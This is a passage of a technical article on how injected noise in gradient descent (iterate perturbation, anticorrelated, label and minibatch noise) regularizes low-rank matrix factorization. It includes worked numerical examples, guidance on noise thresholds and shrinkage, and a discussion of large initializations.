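zₙ₊₁ = wₙ₊₁ − ξₙ₊₁ = wₙ − ξₙ − η∇L(wₙ) = zₙ − η∇L(zₙ + ξₙ).

This is iterate perturbation, where z is the unperturbed parameters and ξ is the discarded noise. The equivalence is exact, so the same smoothed loss and penalty apply. For XXᵀ with Gaussian perturbations, the threshold is again (m+d+1)s².

The user should report z, because w still contains the latest perturbation. In the d = 30 experiment, computing the estimate from w would add about 17 to a total squared error of about 0.5. Most of that increase comes from the products of the signal in X with the leftover noise. Switching off the noise and continuing with plain gradient descent is a different remedy, because it also removes the penalty.

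Anticorrelated noise does not accumulate, because successive perturbations partly cancel. After N steps, the sum of independent after-step perturbations has variance Ns² per parameter, while the anticorrelated ones sum to ξ_N − ξ₀, whose variance never exceeds 2s². A restoring force reduces this difference but does not remove it. If each step multiplies a parameter by ρ, its long-run variance is s²/(1 − ρ²) with independent noise and 2s²/(1 + ρ) with anticorrelated noise. For ρ = 0.99, these are about 50s² and 1.005s². The difference is largest in directions with a weak restoring force, such as the spare column in Ma and colleagues' test.

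### The widening valley

Orvieto and colleagues illustrate the difference with the loss

L(u, v) = ½v²‖u‖²,

where u has d entries and v is a single number. Every point with v = 0 is a minimum. The trace of the Hessian there is ‖u‖², so the valley floor gets flatter as u gets shorter. Plain gradient descent stops wherever it first reaches the floor.

Gradient descent moves along the floor only when v is nonzero, since the gradient with respect to u is v²u. After-step noise makes v nonzero, but it also perturbs u. When the step size is small, the variance of v settles at about s²/(2η‖u‖²), and the gradient then reduces ‖u‖² by about s² per step. The noise in the d entries of u adds ds² per step. ‖u‖² therefore grows by about (d − 1)s² per step, so when d > 1 the iterate drifts towards the sharp end of the valley. The noise level affects the speed of this drift but not its direction.

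Anticorrelated noise reverses the drift. The smoothed loss is

½(v² + s²)(‖u‖² + ds²),

which has its only minimum at u = 0 and v = 0. On average each step multiplies u by about 1 − ηs² when v is near zero, so u shrinks steadily.

The theorem in the paper compares the two methods starting from ‖u‖² = D, for a fixed α below 1. With suitable noise levels, the average of ‖u‖² ends below αD under anticorrelated noise in any dimension, and above D/α under independent noise if the dimension d is large enough. The theorem is stated for d ≥ 2/α², but its proof ends with the stronger requirement d ≥ 2/α⁴. For α = 0.25, these thresholds are 32 and 512. A simulation at d = 100, between these values, agreed with the theorem's conclusion.

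The valley is a simplified version of fitting a linear network with one hidden unit, which predicts v·uᵀx. For input features unrelated to the target, the network's loss reduces to this valley. A good model needs small weights on those features, and small weights lie at the valley's flat end.

### What the experiments found

Orvieto and colleagues compared plain gradient descent, independent after-step noise, anticorrelated noise and minibatch SGD on three problems. The closest to low-rank recovery was matrix sensing with a full 20×20 factor, a symmetric target of rank five and 100 measurements with a little Gaussian noise. The target has 90 degrees of freedom, so 100 measurements are barely enough even if the rank is known. Anticorrelated noise gave the lowest error on new measurements and the smallest Hessian trace at each of three step sizes and three noise levels.

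The ordering was the same in a sparse regression with 100 parameters, 40 data points and 10 nonzero coefficients, where no tuning of independent noise matched the anticorrelated version. Another experiment trained a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. The noise stopped after 250 epochs (passes through the data) so that each run could settle in the nearest minimum. Anticorrelated noise again reached a flatter minimum and a higher test accuracy than independent noise, and it eventually overtook minibatch SGD, which had been ahead for part of the run.

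These results support the claim that independent and anticorrelated noise behave differently. They are weaker evidence about overfitting to observational noise. The regression targets had no errors, and the matrix test used few measurements with small errors, so much of the gain probably came from finding a better matrix among the many that fit the measurements.

### Label noise

Label noise perturbs the training targets. At each step the algorithm adds fresh errors to them, computes the gradient and then discards the errors. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, write the update for a model with predictions fᵢ(θ) as

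θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) − (minibatch noise) + (η/B) Σ εᵢ∇fᵢ(θ),

where εᵢ is the fresh error on target i, and the sum runs over the B data points in the current batch. Each εᵢ multiplies the gradient of one prediction. The matrix of these gradients is the model's Jacobian, and the kick is always a combination of its rows. Label noise can therefore move the parameters only in directions that change some prediction on the training data.

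In the fully observed matrix model, the update becomes

X ← X − η(XXᵀ − Y_sym)X + ηEX,

where E is the symmetrized matrix of fresh errors, whose standard deviation before symmetrizing is δ. The kick is proportional to X, so a column of zeros receives none. After-step noise, by contrast, perturbs every column equally.

Restricting the direction of the noise is enough to create a preference for low rank. Menon, Stromme and Vacher (2026), in *On the implicit regularization of Langevin dynamics with projected noise*, studied models, such as XXᵀ, whose predictions stay the same when a group of rotations acts on the parameters. With noise in all directions, Langevin dynamics has stationary density proportional to exp(−F/T). If the noise is confined to directions perpendicular to the orbit, the set of points reachable by rotation, the dynamics also drift towards parameters with smaller orbits. For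 a square X, the volume of the orbit is proportional to the product of √(λᵢ + λⱼ) over all pairs of eigenvalues of XXᵀ. This product is zero when two or more eigenvalues are zero, so the drift favours low rank.

Menon and colleagues assume noise of equal strength in all permitted directions and a rotationally symmetric starting distribution. Actual label noise varies in strength with X, and its effect on the solution takes a different form.

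### How label noise lowers the trace

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, analysed what happens near parameters that fit the training data exactly. There the gradient of the loss is zero, and only the label noise moves the parameters. The argument, as Damian and colleagues later developed it, has three steps:

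1. The kicks push the parameters off the set of exact fits, and the gradient pulls them back. The balance is a cloud of random fluctuations, known as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, with a variance of about ηδ²/(2B) in each direction that changes the predictions. There are no such fluctuations in the other directions.
2. The loss averaged over this cloud is higher where the surface curves more steeply.
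3. The average gradient over the cloud therefore has a small component towards lower curvature, which moves the parameters along the set of exact fits.

The result is approximately gradient descent on L plus λR, where λ = ηδ²/B and, for small steps, R is a quarter of the trace of the Hessian. With larger steps, the penalty on a direction grows more than proportionally with its curvature. At a curvature of 1/η, half the value at which plain gradient descent becomes unstable, the penalty is about 39 percent larger than the trace formula gives.

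Blanc and colleagues showed that an exact fit attracts label-noise SGD only if it locally minimizes, among exact fits, the average squared length of the prediction gradients. For exact fits, that quantity equals the trace of the Hessian, up to a constant. Their proof covered only a very short distance of movement in the parameters. Damian and colleagues extended the result to long runs, proving that the algorithm comes close to a stationary point of the penalized loss in a number of steps polynomial in the required accuracy.

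For matrix sensing with random Gaussian measurements, Blanc and colleagues' quantity averages 2(d+1)‖X‖². Like the penalty from iterate perturbation, this is a multiple of the nuclear norm, but it does not depend on the number of columns m. Label noise does not perturb columns that are zero, so widening the factorization does not strengthen the penalty.

However, the effect is much weaker and slower. Damian and colleagues' formula, applied to the fully observed matrix model, gives a threshold of about ηδ²(d+1)/4. With d = 30, a step size of 0.01 and label errors as large as the signal entries (δ = 1), this is about 0.08, roughly a tenth of the largest noise eigenvalue in the running example (about 0.8).

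The drift is slow for the same reason. The penalty is proportional to η, and each step moves by η times its gradient, so progress per step is proportional to η² and the drift takes about 1/η² steps. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* shows that, in the limit of small steps, label-noise SGD follows the path of steepest descent of the Hessian trace within the set of exact fits after reaching zero loss. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that, for a class of neural networks, the algorithm gets close to the smallest trace among exact fits after on the order of 1/η² steps, times a logarithm of the accuracy. At a step size of 0.01, the 1/η² factor alone is 10,000 steps, and halving the step size quadruples it.

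Blanc and colleagues saw the two speeds in an experiment with 100×100 matrices of rank five and 2,500 error-free measurements. Training error fell to zero quickly with and without label noise. Test error levelled off at a high value without the noise, but with it continued to fall to zero over a time proportional to 1/η².

*The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* reports a similar comparison for products of several matrices. Its runs used batches of 50 and added fresh Gaussian noise of variance one to exact labels. SGD with label noise reached the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm, while SGD without it found fits with a much larger test loss.

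The form of the penalty depends on the optimizer as well as the noise. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) studies label noise under Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Adam minimizes a different measure of curvature from the trace, and the paper finds this measure to be closer to penalties that favour sparse solutions.

All these results concern data that the model can fit exactly in many ways, so a slow drift can determine which fit the model reaches. Liu and colleagues' problem lacks this range of exact fits, so label noise would need a threshold comparable to the noise eigenvalues. By the formula above, that would require large label errors or large steps.

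### Minibatch noise

Ordinary SGD computes each gradient from a random subset of the data, the minibatch, which adds noise and takes less computation than using the full dataset. The gradient from one data point is its prediction error times the gradient of the prediction. At an exact fit every prediction error is zero, so every minibatch gradient is zero and the noise disappears. This is why Damian and colleagues describe minibatch SGD as stuck when it starts at a poor global minimum.

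Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, worked out how the noise changes during training. They trained a deep linear network, which is a product of several matrices, to reproduce a target matrix from fresh random inputs. The covariance of the gradient noise splits into two terms. One depends on the mismatch between network and target and vanishes at an exact fit. The other comes from label errors and remains even then.

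If the layers are balanced and aligned with the target, each singular value of the product evolves separately. For two layers and error-free labels, the noise variance of a singular value w with target λ is

8(η/B)(λ − w)²w².

The rate at which w changes is zero at w = 0, largest at w = λ/2, and zero again when w reaches λ. With more layers, the peak occurs at a larger w, such as 0.6λ for four layers.

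Corlouer and colleagues found that SGD learned the singular values in the same order as gradient descent, largest first, though usually more slowly. Without label errors, it also ended at the same solution as gradient descent. When they added label errors of variance 0.1, the largest singular value fluctuated around its target at the end of training. The experiments agreed qualitatively with the theory even when the layers were not perfectly balanced or aligned.

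The paper also cites a contrary finding that in diagonal linear networks, a simpler model with one product of numbers per feature, the noise of SGD leads to sparser solutions than gradient descent does. The two results are compatible. When every step uses fresh inputs, only one product matrix reaches zero loss, so noise cannot change which one training reaches. With few data points, many solutions fit, and noise that acts before the fit is exact can affect which of them training reaches.

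Noise in the observations can keep minibatch noise from vanishing at the minimum. Blanc and colleagues point out that label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a data set in which every input appears twice, with targets y + δ and y − δ, so no model can fit both. Similarly, XXᵀ cannot fit an asymmetric noisy matrix Y exactly, because XXᵀ is symmetric and the errors in Y at positions (i, j) and (j, i) can differ. SGD that samples entries of Y therefore stays noisy at the minimum, with leftover errors of typical size σ/√2. The resulting penalty is proportional to ησ², and its strength is not chosen to match the noise eigenvalues.

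The table uses the matrix model, with ∇F(X) = (XXᵀ − Y_sym)X, H the Hessian of F and F_B the loss on a minibatch.

| Method | Update | Average effect | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-step noise | X ← X − η∇F(X) + ξ | No penalty; adds ms² to every eigenvalue of XXᵀ per step | Noise builds up in spare columns |
| Infinitesimal perturbation | Plain steps, with a kick of about 10⁻¹⁵ when the gradient is small | No penalty; escapes saddle points | Needs a nearly low-rank start; noise directions eventually grow |
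| Iterate perturbation | X ← X − η∇F(X + W) | Penalty (s²/2)·tr H | Shrinks the signal too; s must suit σ and m |
| Anticorrelated noise | X ← X − η∇F(X) + ξ_new − ξ_old | Same penalty, acting on X − ξ_new | Reported X still contains the last perturbation |
| Label noise | X ← X − η∇F(X) + ηEX | Penalty of about (ηδ²/8)·tr H near an exact fit | Weak, and takes about 1/η² steps |
| Minibatch noise | X ← X − η∇F_B(X) | No lasting penalty if the data can be fitted exactly | Vanishes at an exact fit, even a poor one |

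## How much noise, what step size and how long to run

Perturbing the iterate requires choosing the noise length ν, the step size η and the number of steps. A theorem by Liu and colleagues covers all three, but only up to unspecified constants. In the worked example below, doubling ν² triples the error, so the constants matter in practice. Random matrix theory gives the missing constant in ν for this model.

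### The theorem

In units where x\* has length one, Liu and colleagues assume the following:

- The true matrix has rank one.
- The errors are independent and sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are no likelier than under some Gaussian distribution, and σ is at most a constant divided by d.
- The symmetrized noise Γ_sym has a typical size. Its spectral norm and the length of Γ_sym x\* are at most C√d·σ, and its Frobenius norm is at most 2dσ. For sub-Gaussian errors, the probability that this fails is exponentially small in d.
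- The start X₀ is bounded and not too close to zero: ‖X₀‖² ≤ 1 − C√d·σ and ‖X₀ᵀx\*‖² ≥ C²dσ².

The user sets ν² = C√(dσ²) and takes a step size η of order σ²/d² or smaller. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖XXᵀ − Y\*‖²/d² ≤ c·σ²/d

at every step from t₀ to T. The waiting time t₀ is of order (1/η)·log(1/(dσ²))·log(1/δ), T is of order 1/η², and c is a constant. A smaller δ also requires a smaller step, in proportion to 1/log(1/δ). The gain over plain gradient descent is a factor of order d. For a true matrix of rank r, Liu and colleagues expect the same argument to give an error of order rσ²/d, but they do not carry it out.

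The condition on the starting point is harder to meet than Liu and colleagues suggest. They propose X₀ = x₀x₀ᵀ, with x₀ uniform in the unit ball, and argue that it qualifies with high probability. Their proof treats the angle between x₀ and x\* as uniform between 0 and 90 degrees, which is true only in two dimensions. In d dimensions, the squared cosine of that angle is typically about 1/d. When σ is of order 1/d, the required minimum is also of order 1/d, so whether a random start qualifies depends on the constants. Most of the ball's volume also lies near its surface, where ‖X₀‖² is too close to 1. A shorter x₀, of length 0.8 for example, avoids this second problem.

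### How the proof works

The proof builds on the split of X into a signal part and an orthogonal part E, written as

X = x\*rᵀ + E, with r = Xᵀx\*.

The vector r records how much of the signal direction each column contains. In these terms the error is

‖XXᵀ − Y\*‖² = (1 − ‖r‖²)² + 2‖Er‖² + ‖EEᵀ‖².

A good estimate therefore needs ‖r‖² close to 1, a small E and a small cross term Er.

The main tool is a property that Liu and colleagues call subspace dissipativity. Let z be the part of the iterate in some subspace, z\* its target there and h the part of the averaged gradient in that subspace. The gradient is dissipative if

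⟨h, z − z\*⟩ ≥ c‖z − z\*‖² − γ

for positive constants c and γ. A step against such a gradient reduces the distance to the target on average, until the squared distance is about γ/c. The proof applies this idea in the following order:

1. The whole iterate stays bounded, with ‖X‖² at most 4d. The gradient is cubic in X, so without this bound a few large steps could spoil the later estimates.
2. The orthogonal part shrinks. The penalty outweighs the noise whatever the value of r, and ‖E‖² falls to order √d·σ.
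3. Meanwhile the signal does not collapse. ‖r‖² stays above ‖Γ_sym x\*‖², which keeps X away from the saddle point at zero. This step relies on the assumption about the start, not on random kicks.
4. Once E is small, ‖r‖² moves to within order √d·σ of 1. The proof needs E to shrink first because a large E can hold the signal down.
5. The cross term ‖Er‖² falls to order dσ².

The cross term Er needs its own argument, because multiplying the bounds on E and r only bounds ‖Er‖² by order √d·σ, which is much larger than the target dσ². With d = 100 and σ = 0.01, these are 0.1 and 0.01. But Er contains only the noise in the combination of columns that carries the signal, and the gradient corrects that combination quickly. Each step shrinks ‖Er‖² by a factor of about 1 − η, while the observational noise adds only about ηdσ², so ‖Er‖² settles at order dσ². The other two terms in the error are also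 of order dσ², and dividing by the d² entries gives an average squared error per entry of order σ²/d.

Each of these claims has to hold along a random path, not only on average. Liu and colleagues handle this with supermartingales, which are random sequences whose expected next value, given the past, is no larger than the current value. Let g be a quantity such as ‖E‖². Dissipativity implies that the expected excess of g over a small floor shrinks by a factor 1 − ηβ per step, where β is the strength of the pull. Dividing the excess at step t by (1 − ηβ)ᵗ therefore gives a supermartingale. This has two consequences:

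- g gets low. After about 1/(ηβ) steps, times a logarithm, the chance that g has never dropped below twice the floor is at most 3/4. Repeating the argument about log(1/δ) times lowers that chance to δ.
- g stays low. If the random part of one step changes g by at most φη, Azuma's inequality, which bounds sums of bounded random jumps, limits the accumulated deviation to about φ√(η/β), up to a logarithm. A small enough step keeps g below four times the floor.

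The end time T comes from the same argument. Azuma's inequality gives a failure probability of about η²δ at each step, and over 1/η² steps these add up to δ. Requiring η³δ per step instead would extend the guarantee to 1/η³ steps and make the logarithm only slightly larger. So the theorem gives no reason to expect the estimate to get worse after T, whereas some methods have to stop before overfitting begins.

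### Where the stated times and steps are too optimistic

The lemma about the orthogonal part has a waiting time of order

(1/(η√(dσ²)))·log(1/(dσ²))·log(1/δ),

which is longer than t₀ by a factor of 1/√(dσ²). Liu and colleagues lose this factor when they add up the waiting times. It reflects the weakness of the pull on E, whose strength is only of order √d·σ, whereas the pull on the signal is of order one. With d = 100 and σ = 0.01 the factor is 10. The theorem survives with the later starting time, because 1/η² is far larger still.

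There is a similar slip in the step size. The lemmas about the signal require η to be of order σ⁴, and the theorem assumes that σ²/d² is small enough to satisfy this. That is true when σ is close to its upper limit of order 1/d. For cleaner data, σ⁴ is smaller than σ²/d², so the proof as written needs the smaller step. For example, with d = 100 and σ = 0.001, σ²/d² is 10⁻¹⁰ and σ⁴ is 10⁻¹².

Both step sizes are much smaller than the method seems to need. The σ²/d² comes from a worst-case bound, in which the squared gradient can be of order d³ and η times that must not exceed dσ². In the example below, linearizing the algorithm around its solution gives the random part of the gradient a squared length of about 0.3, compared with 10⁶ in the worst case. The resulting fluctuations add about 0.07η to the squared error, so a step size of 0.01 would add less than 0.001. The run would also need a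 million times fewer steps than with η = σ²/d² = 10⁻⁸. The calculation holds only near the solution, so a large initialization may need smaller steps at first.

### Matching the noise to the errors in the data

Injected noise must be scaled to the errors in the data to act as a regularizer, because the threshold τ must be at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of those errors. The perturbations that Ma and colleagues use to escape saddle points are tiny and don't need this scaling.

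For large d, the eigenvalues of Γ_sym fill the interval from −b to b, where

b = √(2d)·σ.

The upper end b is the noise edge. Setting the threshold (m+d+1)s² equal to b gives

s² = √(2d)·σ/(m+d+1).

For a square X with columns of fixed length, this is ν² ≈ b/2 = √(d/2)·σ, or about 0.71√(dσ²).

The theorem's constant is larger. Its proof uses ν² ≥ ‖Γ_sym‖₂, which corresponds to C of about 1.41 and a threshold of twice the noise edge. Liu and colleagues used smaller values in their simulations, with C = 0.4 for a rank-one matrix and 0.25 for rank three. With C = 0.4, the threshold is 57 percent of the noise edge.

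The threshold also has to stay below the signal. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, calculated what noise does to a signal with eigenvalue θ when d is large. If θ is above b/2, the largest eigenvalue of the noisy matrix is

y = θ + b²/(4θ),

and the squared cosine between its eigenvector and the true one is 1 − b²/(4θ²). If θ is below b/2, no eigenvalue stands out from the noise, and the top eigenvector contains almost no information about the signal. A threshold at the noise edge therefore keeps every signal that is visible in the eigenvalues, although it leaves little of the faint ones.

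### A worked example

For d = 100, σ = 0.01 and a signal eigenvalue of 1, the numbers below are calculations from the large-d formulas, not simulation results.

1. The noise edge is b = √200 × 0.01 = 0.141.
2. The noise size that puts the threshold there is ν² = 0.141/2.01 = 0.070. The squared entries of the perturbation W then sum to 7, about eight times as much as those of X at the solution.
3. The largest eigenvalue of Y_sym is y = 1 + 0.141²/4 = 1.005, and the squared cosine between its eigenvector and x\* is 0.995.
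4. A rank-one fit with eigenvalue a along that eigenvector has squared error 1 − 2a(0.995) + a². The best rank-one fit has a = 1.005, which gives 0.010.
5. Plain gradient descent fits the same eigenvalue and also all the positive noise eigenvalues. The squares of the positive noise eigenvalues sum to about d²σ²/4 = 0.25. The total squared error is 0.25 + 0.010 = 0.26.
6. With the injected noise, all the noise eigenvalues disappear, and the signal eigenvalue becomes 1.005 − 0.141 = 0.864. The squared error is 1 − 2(0.864)(0.995) + 0.864² = 0.027.

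Gradient descent with injected noise thus has about one tenth the error of plain gradient descent, but still 2.7 times the error of the best rank-one fit. The next table shows the same calculation for other noise sizes. The training loss F at the true matrix is d²σ²/4 = 0.25, including the constant from the antisymmetric part of the data.

| ν² | Threshold | Noise eigenvalues kept | Fitted signal eigenvalue | Squared error | Training loss |
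|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 50 | 1.005 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 0.035 | 0.071 | about 20 | 0.934 | 0.037 | 0.22 |
| 0.053 | 0.106 | about 7 | 0.899 | 0.021 | 0.24 |
| 0.070 | 0.141 | 0 | 0.864 | 0.027 | 0.25 |
| 0.141 | 0.283 | 0 | 0.722 | 0.084 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 or more | 1.005 or more | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The error is lowest when the threshold is about a quarter below the noise edge. A few noise eigenvalues lie just above this threshold, but what remains of them after shrinkage adds less error than a higher threshold would add by shrinking the signal more. *Minimax risk of matrix denoising by singular value thresholding* (Donoho and Gavish, 2013) reports a related pattern, in which the threshold with the best worst-case error falls as the true rank grows relative to the size of the matrix. Raising the threshold adds more error when there are more signal eigenvalues to shrink.

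Setting ν² somewhat too low increases the error only modestly. Halving it from 0.070 raises the error from 0.027 to 0.037, whereas doubling it raises the error to 0.084. But a user who wants an estimate of exactly the right rank should not set ν² below the noise edge.

When the threshold is right at the edge, the largest noise eigenvalues lie almost at the threshold, so the pull on those directions is very weak. Their remnants in XXᵀ shrink only like 1/(2ηt), where t is the number of steps. With η = 0.01, a remnant is still about 0.05 after 1,000 steps. A threshold of twice the edge removes every noise direction at an exponential rate, but it shrinks the signal by twice as much.

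### The cost of shrinkage

For a strong signal, soft-thresholding subtracts far too much. In the example, noise inflates the signal eigenvalue by 0.005, but the threshold subtracts 0.141. A single level of injected noise has to both remove the noise eigenvalues and correct the signal eigenvalue, which require subtracting different amounts.

Statisticians have worked out the best correction. Gavish and Donoho (2014), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Singular Values*, considered an n×n matrix of low rank with independent errors of equal variance in every entry. When n is large and the rank is fixed, the rule with the smallest squared error replaces each singular value y with

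√(y² − 4nσ²),

or with zero if y is below 2√n·σ, the noise edge for non-symmetric matrices. The same reasoning gives √(y² − b²) for the symmetric model. The best eigenvalue to put on a slightly wrong eigenvector is θ times the squared cosine, or θ − b²/(4θ), and this equals √(y² − b²). In the example the rule turns 1.005 into 0.995. The correction gets smaller as the signal gets stronger, roughly in proportion to 1/y.

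A third option is hard thresholding, which keeps large singular values unchanged and sets the others to zero. In *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013), the best cutoff for square matrices is (4/√3)√n·σ, or about 2.31√n·σ. This is higher than the noise edge because a component just above the edge has such an inaccurate direction that including it does more harm than good. For a matrix of rank r, the worst-case total squared errors in this setting are:

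- 2nrσ² for the best shrinkage rule
- 3nrσ² for the best hard threshold
- 5nrσ² for keeping exactly r singular values
- 6nrσ² for the best soft threshold

Donoho and Gavish proved that the error of soft-thresholding grows with the strength of the signal, so it is worst when the signal is infinitely strong. In the symmetric example, the error approaches 1.5b² = 0.03 as the signal grows, while the error of the rank-one fit approaches 0.5b² = 0.01. Nadakuditi (2013) concluded more generally in *OptShrink* that thresholding with any convex penalty, including the nuclear norm, is always suboptimal for this problem.

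Soft-thresholding compares better when the signal is weak. The table gives squared errors for three signal strengths, again calculated with b = 0.141.

| True signal eigenvalue | Estimate of zero | Rank-one fit | Soft threshold at the noise edge | Best shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.008 |

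At a signal eigenvalue of 0.1, the rank-one fit is worse than ignoring the data altogether, and soft-thresholding is slightly better than ignoring it.

Because the threshold is known, a user can undo most of the shrinkage at the end by adding the threshold back to each surviving eigenvalue of XXᵀ. This turns the soft threshold into a hard one and reduces the error in the example to 0.010. When every entry is observed, though, it is simpler to compute the eigenvalues of Y_sym once and apply the best shrinkage rule, without gradient descent. Orvieto and colleagues (2023) similarly do not recommend gradient descent for solving the nuclear-norm problem that noise injection induces. The fully observed model is mainly useful for understanding the method.

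### Switching the noise off

Shrinkage also disappears if the user switches to plain gradient descent for a while. The signal recovers much faster than the overfitting returns. When the signal eigenvalue is near its final value, the remaining gap closes at a rate of about 2ηθ per step, while a noise eigenvalue λ of the data grows back in XXᵀ at a rate of at most 2ηλ. In the example, these rates are 2η and at most 0.28η.

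Suppose that each noise direction still contributes 0.001 to XXᵀ when the injected noise stops, and that η = 0.01. A calculation then gives the following course:

- After about 250 steps, the signal eigenvalue is within 0.001 of 1.005, and the squared error has fallen from 0.027 to about 0.010.
- Until about step 1,000, the error stays below 0.012.
- Around step 1,750, the largest noise eigenvalue has regained half its size, and the error is back to about 0.03.
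- If the run continues, the error approaches the 0.26 of plain gradient descent.

Smaller leftovers lengthen the useful period, but only logarithmically. Dividing them by ten adds about 800 steps.

Because the shrinkage is temporary, the user can instead choose ν so that the threshold is twice the noise edge, which quickly clears out the noise directions, and then turn off the injected noise for a few multiples of 1/η steps. This works only if the signal eigenvalue is well above the threshold and the user stops before the factorization starts to fit the noise.

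*Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) analyzes the timing for plain gradient descent when a product of two or more matrices is fitted to a symmetric target with errors. Its theorem uses two times, one that depends on the L largest eigenvalues of the noisy target and one that depends on the next eigenvalue, and compares the result with the best rank-L approximations. The interval between the two times is long when the gap between the signal and noise eigenvalues is large.

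Orvieto and colleagues also switched the noise off near the end of neural-network training, at epoch 135 of 150 in the ResNet18 runs of their 2023 paper.

### Setting ν when σ is unknown

The formula for ν needs σ, and the data usually contain enough information to estimate it. In a large matrix of low rank, almost all the singular values come from noise, so the median singular value is a good guide to the noise level and a few signal values barely move it. For a square matrix with independent errors of equal variance, the estimate in Gavish and Donoho's 2013 paper amounts to

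σ̂ = y_med/√(0.653·d),

where y_med is the median singular value of Y. Putting this into ν² = √(d/2)·σ gives ν² ≈ 0.875·y_med, with no separate dependence on d. In the example y_med is about 0.081, and the rule returns ν² = 0.071.

The median should come from Y itself, because symmetrizing reduces the noise. If only a symmetric matrix is available, the rule becomes ν² ≈ 1.24 times the median absolute eigenvalue.

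An even simpler estimate of σ works when the errors at positions (i, j) and (j, i) are independent. The true matrix is symmetric, so the difference Yᵢⱼ − Yⱼᵢ contains only noise and has variance 2σ². With d = 100 there are 4,950 such differences, enough to estimate σ to within about 1 percent.

These formulas all assume that the errors are independent and have the same variance. If the errors are correlated, the noise eigenvalues have a different distribution and the constants no longer apply. *ScreeNOT* (2020) gives a more general formula for the best hard threshold under correlated noise. A user can also plot the eigenvalues of Y_sym in decreasing order, find where the isolated large values end and a smooth run of smaller ones begins, and set ν² to half the eigenvalue at that point.

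After a run, several signs show whether ν was right:

- If XXᵀ has a long run of small eigenvalues reaching down to zero, with no gap below the signal, then ν is too small or the run is too short. More steps help only in the second case.
- A final training loss well below d²σ²/4 is a sign of overfitting. In the example, plain gradient descent ends at 0.19 instead of 0.25. A loss well above that value means that the threshold has removed signal.
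- If X shrinks to almost nothing, ν² exceeds half the largest eigenvalue of Y_sym.
- If ν² increases slightly, each signal eigenvalue should fall by about twice the increase, and the number of nonzero eigenvalues should stay the same. If that number falls, some of the eigenvalues were close to the threshold and may be noise.
- If the estimate keeps fluctuating after it has settled, the step size is too large. Reducing η shrinks the fluctuations without changing the threshold.

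For models without a formula for the threshold, the user has to rely on held-out error. In the ResNet18 experiment of Orvieto and colleagues, injecting noise into all the parameters at once improved test accuracy only when s was very small. Above s = 0.1, it reduced accuracy, and the trace of the Hessian rose sharply.

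## Whether it works from a large initialization

Starting gradient descent very close to zero itself reduces overfitting, so injected noise is more useful if it also works from a large initialization. Whether it does depends on the type of noise and on whether the data have one best fit or many.

### The lazy regime

An initialization is large when the initial parameters are at least as big as those of a good solution. In some models, gradient descent from a large initialization reaches zero training loss while the parameters hardly move. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. By their definition, training is lazy if gradient descent follows nearly the same path, until it stops, on the model and on its first-order approximation around the initialization, which is linear in the parameters. Many papers call this the kernel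 regime, because the linear approximation is equivalent to a kernel method, which fits data with a weighted sum of fixed features.

If a linear model can fit the data exactly, gradient descent on the squared loss ends at the exact fit closest to its starting parameters. In the lazy regime, the solution therefore depends on the starting parameters no matter how long training runs.

For a model with output h(w), target y and start w₀, Chizat and colleagues show that training is lazy if

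‖h(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1, where Dh and D²h are the first and second derivatives of the output. The first factor is the distance the output has to move. The rest measures how much the derivative changes along the way. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

A larger initialization makes a model lazy only if the initial output stays bounded. Consider a model with output u² − v², a target of 1 and initial values u = v = α. Its initial output is zero for every α. Small gradient steps keep the product uv constant, so training ends where u² − v² = 1 and uv = α². For α = 10, training ends at u = 10.025 and v = 9.975, so each parameter moves by 0.25%. For α = 0.1, u grows tenfold, to about 1, and v shrinks to 0.01.

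XXᵀ has no term that cancels the output of a large initialization. If X starts at α times the identity, the output α²I grows as fast as the squared derivative, and for large α the quantity above approaches √d/2, which is about 2.7 for d = 30. X has to lose most of its norm before XXᵀ can fit the data, so training cannot be lazy.

Lazy training usually gives worse models. When Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 100-dimensional data generated by a network with three neurons, the test error rose with the size of the initial weights until it matched the linear approximation's error. The convolutional networks they trained on images also did worse in the lazy regime.

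### Complete and incomplete data

When every entry of the matrix is observed, a large start has little lasting effect. Let A be Y_sym for plain gradient descent and Y_sym − τI for iterate perturbation, where τ is the threshold that the injected noise creates. With small steps, and with the random gradient replaced by its average, Z = XXᵀ follows

dZ/dt = AZ + ZA − 2Z²,

where t is the step size times the number of steps. If Z starts at an invertible matrix Z₀, its inverse obeys a linear equation with the solution

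Z(t)⁻¹ = e^(−At) Z₀⁻¹ e^(−At) + 2∫₀ᵗ e^(−2As) ds.

The solution depends on the initialization only through its inverse, so a larger initialization has less influence. In a direction where A has eigenvalue μ, XXᵀ is at most μ/(1 − e^(−2μt)) at time t, however large it was initially. This bound is 1.16 for μ = 1 and t = 1, and 1/(2t) for μ = 0.

A large initialization limits the step size. For example, when α = 10, the theorem of Chou and colleagues requires η below 0.0025. With a suitable step size, plain gradient descent loses its dependence on the initialization and then overfits, because A still contains the positive noise eigenvalues.

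The result is different when some entries are unobserved. Suppose a 2×2 matrix has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros off the diagonal, and the bottom right entry is unobserved. The lowest-rank completion has a zero there. If X starts at α times the identity, plain gradient descent fits the observed entries but never changes the second row of X, so its estimate of the missing entry stays at α².

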